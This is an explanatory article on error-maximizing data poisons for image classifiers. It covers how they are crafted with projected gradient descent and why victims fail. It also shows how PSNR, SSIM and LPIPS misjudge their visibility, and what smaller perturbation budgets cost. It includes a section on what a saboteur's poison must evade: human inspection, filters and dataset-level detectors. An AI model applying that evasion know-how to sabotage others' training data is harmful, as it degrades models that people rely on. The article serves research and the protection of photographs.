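# How well adversarial data poisons can be hidden: small budgets, perceptual limits and low-frequency patterns

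## What is an error-maximizing poison, and from whom must it hide?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. Some poisoners want to cause a single mistake or plant a trigger they can set off later. Availability poisoning instead aims to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary data in general. Error-maximizing poisons do this to image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The poisoner takes a training photograph, computes a faint pattern of pixel changes that would make an already trained neural network misclassify it, adds the pattern, and leaves the correct label in place. A new network trained on enough of these photographs fits them almost perfectly but fails on unaltered ones.

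### The poisoner and the victim

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner may alter every training image, within a fixed limit per pixel, but does not know the victim's network architecture, random starting weights or training routine. The victim trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The lower that network's accuracy on clean test images, the stronger the poison.

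*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports that availability attacks need a high poison rate, usually 100%, to stay effective. A dilution test by Fowl and colleagues shows how quickly the effect fades. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and left a tenth of the pictures clean. A network trained on the clean tenth alone reached 82.30% accuracy, and adding the poisoned nine tenths raised that to 85.34%. With half the pictures clean, accuracy was 92.48% on the clean half alone and 92.20% with the poisoned half added. So the network learned almost nothing from the poisoned pictures, but they barely interfered with what it learned from the clean ones.

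The assumption that the victim trains from scratch is also strong, because many practitioners instead fine-tune a network already trained on a large image collection. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects unlearnable examples, which are images altered so that models trained on them generalize badly. One of the poisons it tested was error-minimizing, meaning that its perturbations lower the loss so that the network learns them instead of the picture. A network trained on this poison from scratch reached only 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a pretrained network of the same design reached 61.82%. None of the six existing methods compared was an error-maximizing poison, so the experiment does not show how far pretraining would protect a victim from one.

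### From two nested problems to one

What the poisoner would like to solve is an optimization problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation added to it. $F$ is a network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the ordinary images with their labels, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the size limit. In the upper line, the attacker chooses perturbations that make the loss on ordinary images as large as possible. In the lower line, the victim gets the weights by training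 on the perturbed images.

This is intractable for a deep network. The poisoner would have to run the victim's entire training, then compute derivatives back through every weight update, each time they wanted to improve the perturbations by a single step.

Fowl and colleagues get round the difficulty by dropping the inner problem altogether. They train one network on clean data, freeze its weights at $\theta^*$, and use this *crafting model* as a fixed target. The untargeted version of the poison pushes each image away from its own class:

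$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i)$$

The class-targeted version pulls each image toward a chosen wrong class:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

The function $g$ gives every class a different wrong class as its target. On CIFAR-10, $g$ shifted each label three places along the list, so the target for cats was frog and the target for frogs was truck.

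Both formulas describe images that fool the crafting model, and neither includes the victim. Experiments show that a different network trained on such images does badly on clean ones, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Because each term of the sum involves only one image, the simplification also lets a company perturb photographs as they arrive, provided it already has a network trained on clean data. The paper lists this requirement among the limitations of its method.

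To solve either problem they use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard procedure for making adversarial examples, as researchers call inputs altered to fool a trained model. For the untargeted poison, one step in its usual form is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

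At each step, the poisoner feeds the current version of the image through the crafting model and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The poisoner then moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction and brings any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. For the class-targeted poison, the plus sign becomes a minus and $g(y)$ replaces $y$.

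The limit $\varepsilon$ is the norm budget, which Fowl and colleagues set at 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value changes by more than 8 levels, about 3% of the range. They run 250 steps per image, applying random differentiable transformations to the image as they do so.

Untargeted poisons made with more steps reduced the victim's accuracy further. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, had 16.53%, 9.87% and 6.25% accuracy after training on poisons made with 50, 100 and 250 steps, respectively.

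### Why the victim fails

The last of those figures is the usual baseline for error-maximizing poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches 94.56% accuracy on the test set, while the same architecture trained on the 250-step poison reaches 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The crafting model was also a ResNet-18, but the victim does not need to share its architecture. Across five victim architectures, accuracy ranged from 6.11% to 10.98%.

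A network trained on images with random noise of the same size still reaches 90.52% accuracy. The poison's damage must therefore come from its particular pattern, since a disturbance of this size doesn't by itself make the training images too unlike real ones to be useful.

Fowl and colleagues say in their appendix that untargeted poisons vary with the starting perturbation, and that their untargeted figures, including the 6.25%, come from one of their better poisoned datasets. Later papers seldom repeat this caveat. The class-targeted poison is more stable and left the same victim with 7.25% accuracy. It is also far stronger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where it left the victim with 1.45% accuracy, against 36.63% for the untargeted version. Fowl and colleagues suspect that, with so many classes, untargeted perturbations concentrate in a few of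 them and the victim learns to ignore the resulting features.

Accuracy below chance suggests that the victim has learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbation carries real features of another class, which the network can use even though people hardly see them. A dog image perturbed toward "cat" carries cat features but keeps the label "dog". The victim learns to associate those features with dogs, so it later classifies clean cats as dogs.

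Several of their experiments bear this out:

- The victim fits the poisoned training images almost perfectly, at 99.99%, but gets only 6.16% of the same images right once the perturbations are gone. Training has worked, on the wrong features.
- With class-targeted poisons, the victim's mistakes on clean images follow the crafting pattern: it confuses the same pairs of classes.
- When the authors gave each poisoned image the label that the crafting model assigns to it, so that the dog with cat features became a "cat", accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to between 75.69% and 78.98%, depending on how they encoded the labels.
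- In a variation on the relabelling test they removed every image of a cat from the relabelled training set. The network still recognized clean cats at test time, although the only "cats" in its training set were pictures of airplanes, the one class that the three-place shift pushes toward "cat".

Relabelling could work simply because the crafting model's labels leak information about its decision boundaries, whatever the images show. A network trained on pictures of house numbers, with labels assigned by the crafting model, reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The labels therefore do leak information, but not enough to explain the much higher accuracy achieved with relabelled poisons. A victim could not use relabelling as a defence, because it requires the crafting model, and training one requires clean data that the victim lacks.

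When the crafting model had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resist small perturbations, its poisons were nearly harmless, and a ResNet-18 victim kept 81.79% accuracy. This also fits the account that the poison consists of the brittle features ordinary networks rely on, because an adversarially trained model lacks those features.

### Final accuracy and peak accuracy

All the accuracies so far were measured at the end of training. But a network passes through its training set many times, and its accuracy on clean images can be higher or lower after an earlier pass, or epoch, than after the last. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) therefore recorded both the test accuracy after 100 epochs and the highest test accuracy at any epoch for each poison. They rebuilt the 250-step poison from Fowl and colleagues'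 code and made versions with fewer steps.

| PGD steps | Crafting model | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 61.84 | 83.43 |
| 100 | ResNet-50 | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| 250 | ResNet-18 | 8.15 | 57.30 |

The rebuilt 250-step poison is about as strong as the original, judged by final accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it slightly less effective because they compare its 8.15% with 6.25%. But they rebuilt the class-targeted version, for which the original figure is 7.25%, so the gap is less than one percentage point.

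The poison does less damage when measured by peak accuracy. A victim who stops training at epoch 8 has a network that is right 57.30% of the time, seven times as often as the one at the end of the run. Clean accuracy is about 94%, so early stopping recovers somewhat more than half of the accuracy lost to the poison. The resulting model is still much worse than one trained on clean data, but it isn't useless.

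The order of two poisons can also reverse depending on whether they are compared by final or peak accuracy. A sample-wise error-minimizing poison in the same experiments, with a separate perturbation for each image, had a final accuracy of 32.83% and a peak of 33.77%. It looks far weaker than the 250-step poison at the end of training but far stronger against a victim who can pick the best epoch. Among the poisons tested, those whose training loss falls quickly tend to have lower peaks, probably because a slowly learned perturbation leaves the network time to learn some genuine content first.

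The last two rows of the table cannot show whether 250 steps are worse than 100 for peak accuracy, because the authors also used different networks to craft the two poisons. They do argue that stronger attacks fail to make stronger poisons, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the crafting model.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence, because practitioners routinely keep the best epoch whether or not they suspect poisoning. It works only if the images used to choose that epoch are clean. A victim who scraped the whole dataset would normally set part of it aside for validation, and that part is poisoned too. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, point out that such a victim sees high validation accuracy and believes that training has gone well. For an error-minimizing poison,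 they measured 99.99% accuracy on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones. They don't report this comparison for an error-maximizing poison, but the same should hold for the class-targeted kind, where a held-out dog image carries the same misleading cat features as the dog images in the training set.

The final figure therefore applies to a victim with no clean images, and the peak figure to one with enough to choose a good checkpoint. A hundred clean labelled images are enough, because the sampling error is then around five percentage points, which is small enough to tell 57% from 8%. So the peak matters to anyone who can photograph or hand-check a hundred examples.

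### A person, a filter and a detector

An otherwise effective poison can fail if it is detected or removed before the victim trains on it. Three observers could catch it, and they have very different resources.

A person looking at a poisoned image usually has no original to compare it with, which helps the poisoner. Illustrations in research papers tend to obscure this advantage because they show the clean image beside the altered one. Without the original, a viewer must judge from general knowledge of what photographs look like, and so would find speckle suspicious in a clear sky but not in gravel. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, citing earlier studies, treat changes within 8/255 as imperceptible. Fowl and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge a trade-off between visual similarity and the strength of the poison.

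A filter alters every image in the same way, without checking whether it is poisoned. Common filters are JPEG compression, resizing and blurring. They can weaken a poison that nobody suspects, since platforms routinely re-encode pictures, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations. To hide from a filter, a poison must survive it, so the perturbation must sit in the part of the image that the filter keeps. Random transformations during training have a similar effect to filters. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, found that such transformations restore most of the accuracy lost to the error-maximizing poison at 8/255.

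A detector decides whether data has been poisoned. It may judge a single image from its pixels alone, or a whole dataset, where it can look for regularities that repeat over thousands of images and line up with their labels. Zhu and colleagues, for example, train a very simple classifier on the suspect dataset and flag the dataset if the classifier does too well, since a simple classifier should struggle with real photographs. Like a person, a detector normally has no originals to compare with, but it can add up evidence too faint for a person to notice, so a pattern that no one would see in one picture may be clear across 50,000.

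Success with one observer is therefore weak evidence of success with the others. A single round of compression can remove a perturbation that people cannot see, and a perturbation coarse enough to survive compression may be visible.

### What the protector and the saboteur need

These methods are mostly meant to protect people who post photographs and then lose control over them. Perturbing a photograph before release is one of the few technical measures left to them. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that alters its users' pictures before displaying them, so that scraped copies are worthless for training. They also tested a smaller case in face recognition, poisoning only the photographs of 50 people in a training set with 10,525 others. The network's accuracy on those 50 fell from 86% to 8%. A small group can therefore protect itself without controlling the whole dataset,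 as long as the recognizer isn't trained on any clean pictures of the group's members.

A protector's first concern is the human observer, because the photographs are for friends, customers or admirers, and visible noise defeats the purpose of sharing them. Filters are the next concern, because the upload itself may apply one. Zhang and colleagues stress that the protector cannot revise a perturbation after release, while whoever collects the images can try new countermeasures for years.

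Detection alone does not harm an owner who wants to keep their photographs out of training, since a scraper may discard the photographs it flags. The owner is harmed if the scraper instead cleans them and trains on the result.

By contrast, a saboteur who wants someone else's model to fail is completely defeated if the victim discards the poisoned images. In the dilution test, a victim who throws out the poison does about as well as one who keeps it alongside clean data. The poison must therefore get past anyone who inspects the dataset, the victim's routine preprocessing and any statistical test. It also has to make up nearly all of the training data, or nearly all of the data for the classes under attack, so each of these checks has thousands of chances to expose it.

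## How is the visibility of a poison measured?

Papers on poisoning nearly always measure visibility with a formula rather than by testing whether people notice the poison. The formula gives a number for the difference between the altered image and the original, which a viewer seldom has. Formulas vary in what they count as a difference, so the same poison can do well on one and badly on another.

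### Norms and PSNR

Let $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ be the changes to an image's $n$ colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels square with three colours per pixel, so $n$ is 3,072. A photograph 224 pixels square, a common size for ImageNet experiments, has 150,528 values. The two usual norms are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}$$

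The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the norm budget ε caps it. It does not depend on how many values change, so a perturbation that moves one value by 8 levels out of 255 has the same ℓ∞ norm as one that moves all of them by 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm combines the changes across the whole image, so the same limit allows a smaller typical change per value in a larger image. Some poisons have an ℓ2 limit of 1 instead of a per-pixel budget. That limit allows a root-mean-square change of 4.6 levels on a CIFAR-10 picture, but only about two thirds of a level on the larger photograph.

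Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes the dependence on size by averaging the squared changes:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\delta_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}=20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. As the last expression shows, it is the ℓ2 norm adjusted for image size, on a logarithmic scale, so it misses the same differences as the ℓ2 norm.

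The norm budget guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no value changes by more than ε, the mean squared error is at most ε², and therefore

$$\mathrm{PSNR}\ge 20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon)$$

The minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 30.1 dB for a budget of 8/255, 36.1 dB for 4/255 and 42.1 dB for 2/255, so each halving of the budget adds 6 dB. A poison has the minimum PSNR only if it changes every value by the full budget. Random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, where ε is the budget, has a mean squared error of ε²/3. Its PSNR is therefore 4.8 dB above the minimum, or about 34.8 dB for a budget of 8/255.

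Every perturbation within 8/255 has a PSNR above 30 dB, whatever it looks like, so this common quality threshold cannot separate visible poisons from hidden ones within that limit. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) treats a PSNR above 30 dB, together with a high score on a second measure, as a sign of a high-quality image, and concludes that nearly all the poisons it compares are hard to see. Its own poison, crafted with a simple linear classifier, scores 30.2 dB. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 7.9 levels, so almost every value in the image must be changed by the 8-level limit or close to it.

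### The error-maximizing poison beside the others

*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Meng, Yi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of PSNR that includes an error-maximizing poison, the class-targeted version, listed as TAP. The paper's own method uses a neural network to hide a second picture inside each photograph, such as a desk inside a picture of a snake, so that the victim model learns the desk. The paper reports PSNR on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the results of training a ResNet-18 on each poison. The last column below converts each PSNR into a root-mean-square change.

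| Poison | Victim's accuracy (%) | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pictures, one per class | 2.42 | 36.25 | 3.9 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 7.96 | 35.86 | 4.1 |
| Error-minimizing | 28.99 | 34.17 | 5.0 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 14.78 | 33.96 | 5.1 |
| LSP (coloured patches) | 18.18 | 23.59 | 16.9 |

For the error-maximizing poison the conversion is

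$$255\times 10^{-35.86/20}\approx 4.1$$

A typical value therefore moves by about 4 levels, half the budget of 8. Random noise filling the same budget would move values slightly more, by 4.6 levels on average. The poisoner's gradient steps evidently leave many values well inside the limit.

The error-maximizing poison scores 1.7 dB better than the error-minimizing one, a difference of about one level per value. It also does more damage in this test, so on this dataset the poisoner did not have to alter the images more to get a stronger effect. A victim trained on clean images from the same subset reached 63.93% accuracy.

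Meng and colleagues claim superior image quality for their method, but its PSNR is only 0.39 dB higher than that of the error-maximizing poison. That is a difference of less than a fifth of a level in the amount of change, which nobody could see. If hidden pictures are harder to notice, the reason must be where the changes fall. Meng and colleagues train their network to leave the coarse, low-frequency part of the image nearly untouched, on the grounds that changes to fine detail are harder to detect. PSNR cannot reflect this because it stays the same however the changes are rearranged.

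The last row compares poisons with different budgets. LSP enlarges random numbers into a mosaic of coloured patches that differs from class to class. Meng and colleagues give its limit as an ℓ2 norm of 1, but that would guarantee a PSNR of at least 34.9 dB on a CIFAR-10 image, and more on a larger one. The LSP images they scored must have had a much looser limit.

An extreme case shows how little PSNR depends on the pattern of a change. Turning 13 pixels white in an all-black 224 × 224 image gives a PSNR of about 35.9 dB, the same as that of the error-maximizing poison, although anyone would notice the white dots. The norm budget rules out this change, since those pixels change by 255 levels. But even within the budget, PSNR doesn't distinguish between a smooth tint, a fine speckle and a repeated grid with the same mean squared error.

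PSNR can also be low when the images look identical. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by large amounts. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) lists such shifts, small rotations and slight blur as classic failures of pixel-by-pixel distances.

### SSIM and noise on a clear sky

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. For a patch $x$ of the original and the same patch $y$ of the altered image, the standard formula is

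$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two patches. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, keep the fraction stable when a patch is dark or uniform. The factors containing $\mu$ compare brightness and those containing $\sigma$ compare contrast and structure. Identical patches score 1.

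Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on what lies underneath the noise. Suppose the budget is 4/255 and a poison moves every value up or down by the full 4 levels, with no relation to the picture. On a patch of perfectly even sky, the original has no variance, and the score is

$$\frac{58.5}{4^2+58.5}\approx 0.79$$

On a patch of gravel whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the same noise gives 0.995. The PSNR is 36.1 dB in both places, although the noise is easier to see on the sky.

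However, the final score is an average over the whole image, so it can be high even when one part scores badly. In this example, a photograph that is one tenth sky and nine tenths gravel would score 0.974, above the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues take as a sign of high quality, even though noise is most visible in the sky. None of the comparisons of poisons discussed here scores flat regions separately, so they don't show how small a budget would have to be to hide noise in a clear sky.

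SSIM also has a weakness with smooth changes. Raising every value in a uniform mid-grey patch by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998, because the variance stays the same and the average hardly changes. Adding speckle of plus or minus 8 levels instead gives an SSIM of 0.48, even though both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and PSNR. A low-frequency poison can therefore score very well on SSIM and still be visible.

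The pattern of a poison's changes also affects its measured scores. Liu and colleagues report 30.2 dB both for their own poison and for NTGA, a poison crafted with a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks. The total amount of change is therefore the same, but the SSIM is 0.95 for theirs and 0.98 for NTGA. These scores are probably for CIFAR-10, which they used by default and for their example images. CUDA is the exception in their comparison, because it passes all the images of a class through the same random filter and has no per-pixel limit. It scores 18.8 dB with an SSIM of 0.80, and its typical change is about 29 levels.

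### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Both go through a convolutional network that someone has already trained to classify photographs. Each layer $l$ of the network produces a grid of feature vectors, $H_l$ high and $W_l$ wide, and the distance is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{x}^l_{ij}-\hat{y}^l_{ij})\big\rVert_2^2$$

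The hats mean that each vector has been scaled to length 1. At every position, the formula subtracts one image's features from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight in $w_l$, and squares the length of the resulting vector. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. A distance of 0 means that the network's features for the two images match.

Researchers fitted the LPIPS weights to predict which of two distorted versions of a reference image people would judge closer to it. Kettunen and colleagues compare how well different measures predict such judgments, where random guessing would score 50%. The ℓ2 distance and SSIM both score 63%, LPIPS scores 69% to 70% depending on the network, and people score 73.9%. LPIPS therefore closes somewhat more than half of the gap between the older measures and a human judge.

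Those figures don't measure how well people spot a poison. The participants chose which of two visible distortions was worse, and were not asked whether they could see any change at all. A measure that correctly ranks heavy blur against heavy noise may still be unreliable near the threshold of visibility. The dataset also contains no perturbations computed to mislead a network. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023), it contains traditional distortions and the output of image-processing algorithms for tasks such as deblurring, colouring and enlarging pictures.

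### Good scores for visible patches

In *Segue*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to compare poisons for face photographs. They added perturbations within 8/255 to WebFace10, a set of photographs of ten people. They did not test error-maximizing poisons, so the results apply to the measures and the budget, but only indirectly to those poisons.

The five methods have similar PSNR, between 30.18 and 32.45 dB. LSP scores much better than the others on the other two measures, with an SSIM of 0.968 and an LPIPS distance of 0.049. The other four have SSIM scores between 0.651 and 0.763 and LPIPS distances between 0.159 and 0.310. Yet the paper describes LSP's patches as visible to the human eye, a criticism it makes of no other method. The mid-grey patch above suggests why LSP's SSIM is so high. The shift is nearly constant inside each coloured block, so SSIM falls mainly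 along the edges between blocks. LPIPS also fails here, although its designers fitted it to human judgments.

Segue, the paper's own method, has a PSNR of 30.54 dB and an SSIM of 0.673 on these faces, while Liu and colleagues' poison has nearly the same PSNR but an SSIM of 0.95. Both use a budget of 8/255. Much of the gap in SSIM probably comes from the images. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, an SSIM patch may cover only smooth cheek or plain background, whereas a patch of the same size covers a large part of a CIFAR-10 picture and nearly always contains strong edges. An SSIM threshold that suits one dataset therefore means little on another. Four of the five poisons fall below the 0.95 standard on face photographs, the kind people most want to protect, even though all five stay within the budget that papers routinely call imperceptible.

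### Perceptual measures under attack

The error with LSP was accidental, because nobody designed its patches to score well. Kettunen and colleagues showed how to deliberately produce far larger errors in LPIPS with the same gradient methods that fool classifiers.

One attack on LPIPS started with a photograph $a$ and an unrelated photograph $b$. It searched for an image as close as possible to $b$ in ℓ2 distance, while keeping its LPIPS distance from $a$ within that of a slightly noisy copy of $a$. Across 30 photographs, the resulting images were about 16 times as far from the original in ℓ2 distance as the noisy copy was, and some looked very different from the original. Their LPIPS distance from it was still no larger than the noisy copy's. If a poisoner uses LPIPS as the limit during crafting, the optimizer could likewise make obvious changes that LPIPS scores as small.

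The other attack does the opposite, keeping the ℓ2 change small while maximizing the LPIPS distance. Under the VGG-based version of LPIPS, the distance between the altered image and its original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset.

Both attacks work because LPIPS is extremely sensitive to some small changes in an image and hardly sensitive to others. For a small change $v$, the distance is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Hv$, where $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives. LPIPS grows fastest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue and hardly grows along the one with the smallest. Kettunen and colleagues examined ten images and found that the largest eigenvalue was on average about 112 million times the smallest. Two changes with the same ℓ2 norm can therefore differ by that factor in LPIPS distance, and some real distortions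 barely change it. Because this is a property of LPIPS itself, a poison could fall in an insensitive direction even if nobody aimed for one.

Other measures have the same problem. Ghildyal and Liu collected 12,227 cases in which everyone asked had picked the same one of two images as closer to a reference. They then perturbed that image until the measure under test ranked the other one closer. All the measures they tried, traditional and learned, were vulnerable to common attacks. In one of their illustrations, a root-mean-square change of 2.1 levels, about half the typical change in the error-maximizing poison, reversed LPIPS's ranking.

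In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) cut LPIPS's agreement with human choices by up to 15 percentage points using a budget of 8/255. On images from deblurring algorithms, agreement fell from 61% to about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In another test, they let every colour value change by up to 0.05 and pushed nearly all of the ImageNet validation images they tried past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, above which earlier work considered differences observable.

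This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change of 0.05 is almost 13 levels, some 60% more than the usual poisoning budget, and the paper simply treats it as nearly imperceptible. If people can see the change, a high LPIPS distance is correct. Kettunen and colleagues' second attack has a similar weakness, since it assumes that images a small ℓ2 distance apart look the same. Their first attack needs no such assumption, because its output is plainly a different picture.

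LPIPS probably overestimates the visibility of error-maximizing poisons. It measures the change in a network's features, and the poisoner computes the perturbation to change a network's features as much as possible for a small change in pixels. Such a poison will probably have a larger LPIPS distance than random noise of the same norm, whether or not it is easier to see. If the poisoner optimizes against LPIPS directly, LPIPS can underestimate the poison's visibility instead.

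Two variants of LPIPS are more robust to attack. Kettunen and colleagues propose E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many random shifts, flips and recolourings of both images. Under their first attack, the resulting distance stayed within about 3 times that of the noisy copy, down from 16 times, and agreement with human choices remained at 69%. R-LPIPS refits the weights on adversarially perturbed images and also loses less agreement with human choices under attack. None of the three comparisons of poisons uses either variant.

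### What people have actually judged

None of those three comparisons used recruited viewers either. Meng and colleagues report a subjective evaluation, but it consists of printed examples and a statement that their own are harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues also print examples, next to perturbations magnified 30 times. Magnification makes the pattern easier to see but doesn't show whether it is visible at its real strength. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the claim that 8/255 is imperceptible. For error-maximizing poisons, then, claims of imperceptibility in this literature are based on norms, image-quality scores and the researchers' own inspection.

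The missing experiment would not be difficult. Participants would view photographs one at a time, at normal viewing size and without seeing any originals, and say whether each had been altered. Half would be poisoned. A second group could compare each poisoned photograph with its original, which would show how much it helps the poisoner when viewers lack the original. With 1,000 independent answers, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% detection rate from the 50% expected by guessing. The photographs would need to include skies, walls and skin as well as foliage, with results reported separately for each, because an average over all of them would hide the same weakness that SSIM hides.

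## How much strength does a smaller norm budget cost?

The most direct way to make a poison harder to see is to lower the norm budget ε. If an image stores colours as whole numbers, a budget of 8/255 allows 17 possible changes to each value, 4/255 allows nine and 2/255 allows five. In the main experiments on error-maximizing poisons, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 reduces the damage by 3% to 38%, depending on the dataset and the version of the poison. A better crafting method can recover much of that loss. On CIFAR-10, the best poison at 2/255 does more damage than the original method's poison at 4/255.

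### Halving the budget

Fowl and colleagues crafted poisons at both budgets by running their 250-step attack on a ResNet-18, and then trained new ResNet-18 victims on the results. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the victim's accuracy after training on clean images, and $A_8$ and $A_4$ are its accuracies after training on the two poisons, the share of the damage that survives the halving is

$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_4}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_8}$$

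Clean accuracy is 94.56% on CIFAR-10 and 66.56% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Version of the poison | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Damage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 6.25 | 40.14 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-targeted | 7.25 | 23.79 | 81 |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | 36.63 | 45.07 | 72 |
| ImageNet | Class-targeted | 1.45 | 3.57 | 97 |

A smaller budget weakens the wrong-class features in each image but leaves the genuine features at full strength, so the victim model presumably learns more from the genuine ones. This would fit Fowl and colleagues' explanation of why the poison works, which they did not test at different budgets.

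The class-targeted and untargeted poisons look equally strong on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because both push accuracy below chance, leaving little accuracy for either to remove. At 4/255 the class-targeted poison lowers accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points more than the untargeted one on all five victim architectures. This may be because a class-targeted poison gives every dog image features of the same wrong class, so even a faint signal predicts the label "dog" across thousands of images. An untargeted poison can spread the dog images over several wrong classes, which makes each signal a less reliable predictor of the label.

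The loss of strength also depends on the victim model. With the untargeted poison at 4/255, accuracy ranges from 33.99% for MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, to 52.97% for VGG19, an older, plain convolutional network. The poison keeps 68% of its damage against MobileNetV2 but only 48% against VGG19. The class-targeted poison keeps between 75% and 84% of its damage, and accuracy ranges only from 20.53% to 28.49%. VGG19 is again the most resistant. The untargeted poison does not quite halve VGG19's accuracy, which falls from 92.24% to 52.97%, although Fowl and colleagues write that their poisons more than halve the accuracy of these models even under tight limits.

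The strength of untargeted poisons varies with their starting perturbation, so a luckier start at the larger budget could explain part of the gap between 6.25% and 40.14%. This problem is less likely to affect the class-targeted comparison.

Fowl and colleagues also suggest that a protector could lower the budget for face photographs when users want cleaner pictures. But they tested faces only at 8/255, so it is unknown how much a lower budget would weaken the poison.

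### Why the class-targeted poison loses so little on ImageNet

Fowl and colleagues offer their hypothesis about concentrated perturbations to explain why the class-targeted poison beats the untargeted one on ImageNet. They do not explain why halving the budget weakens the class-targeted poison so little, and the three possibilities below are conjecture.

The poison may be stronger than it needs to be. At 8/255 it leaves the victim with only 1.45% accuracy, so a poisoner can weaken it somewhat and still destroy almost all of the victim's accuracy. The choice of measure also exaggerates the difference between the datasets. Halving the budget multiplies the victim's remaining accuracy by 2.5 on ImageNet and by 3.3 on CIFAR-10, a much smaller difference than the figures of 97% and 81% suggest.

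Image size may help too. For a small perturbation, the largest change in the crafting model's loss is roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The sum runs over every colour value, and an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels square has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large effect, though the poisoner doesn't gain a full factor of 49 because the individual derivatives are usually smaller in a larger image. In the ℓ2 norm, a budget of 4/255 on the photograph allows 3.5 times as much total change as 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 picture. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because the untargeted poison can change just as many values and keeps only 72% of its damage.

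The third possibility is that the wrong classes are more similar to the true ones on ImageNet. Its class list tends to place related classes near each other, so Fowl and colleagues' three-place label shift often gives a bird another bird as its target. Their printed example perturbs a hen toward "ostrich". A small perturbation may be enough to shift an image between two such classes, whereas the pairs on CIFAR-10, such as cat and frog, are less alike.

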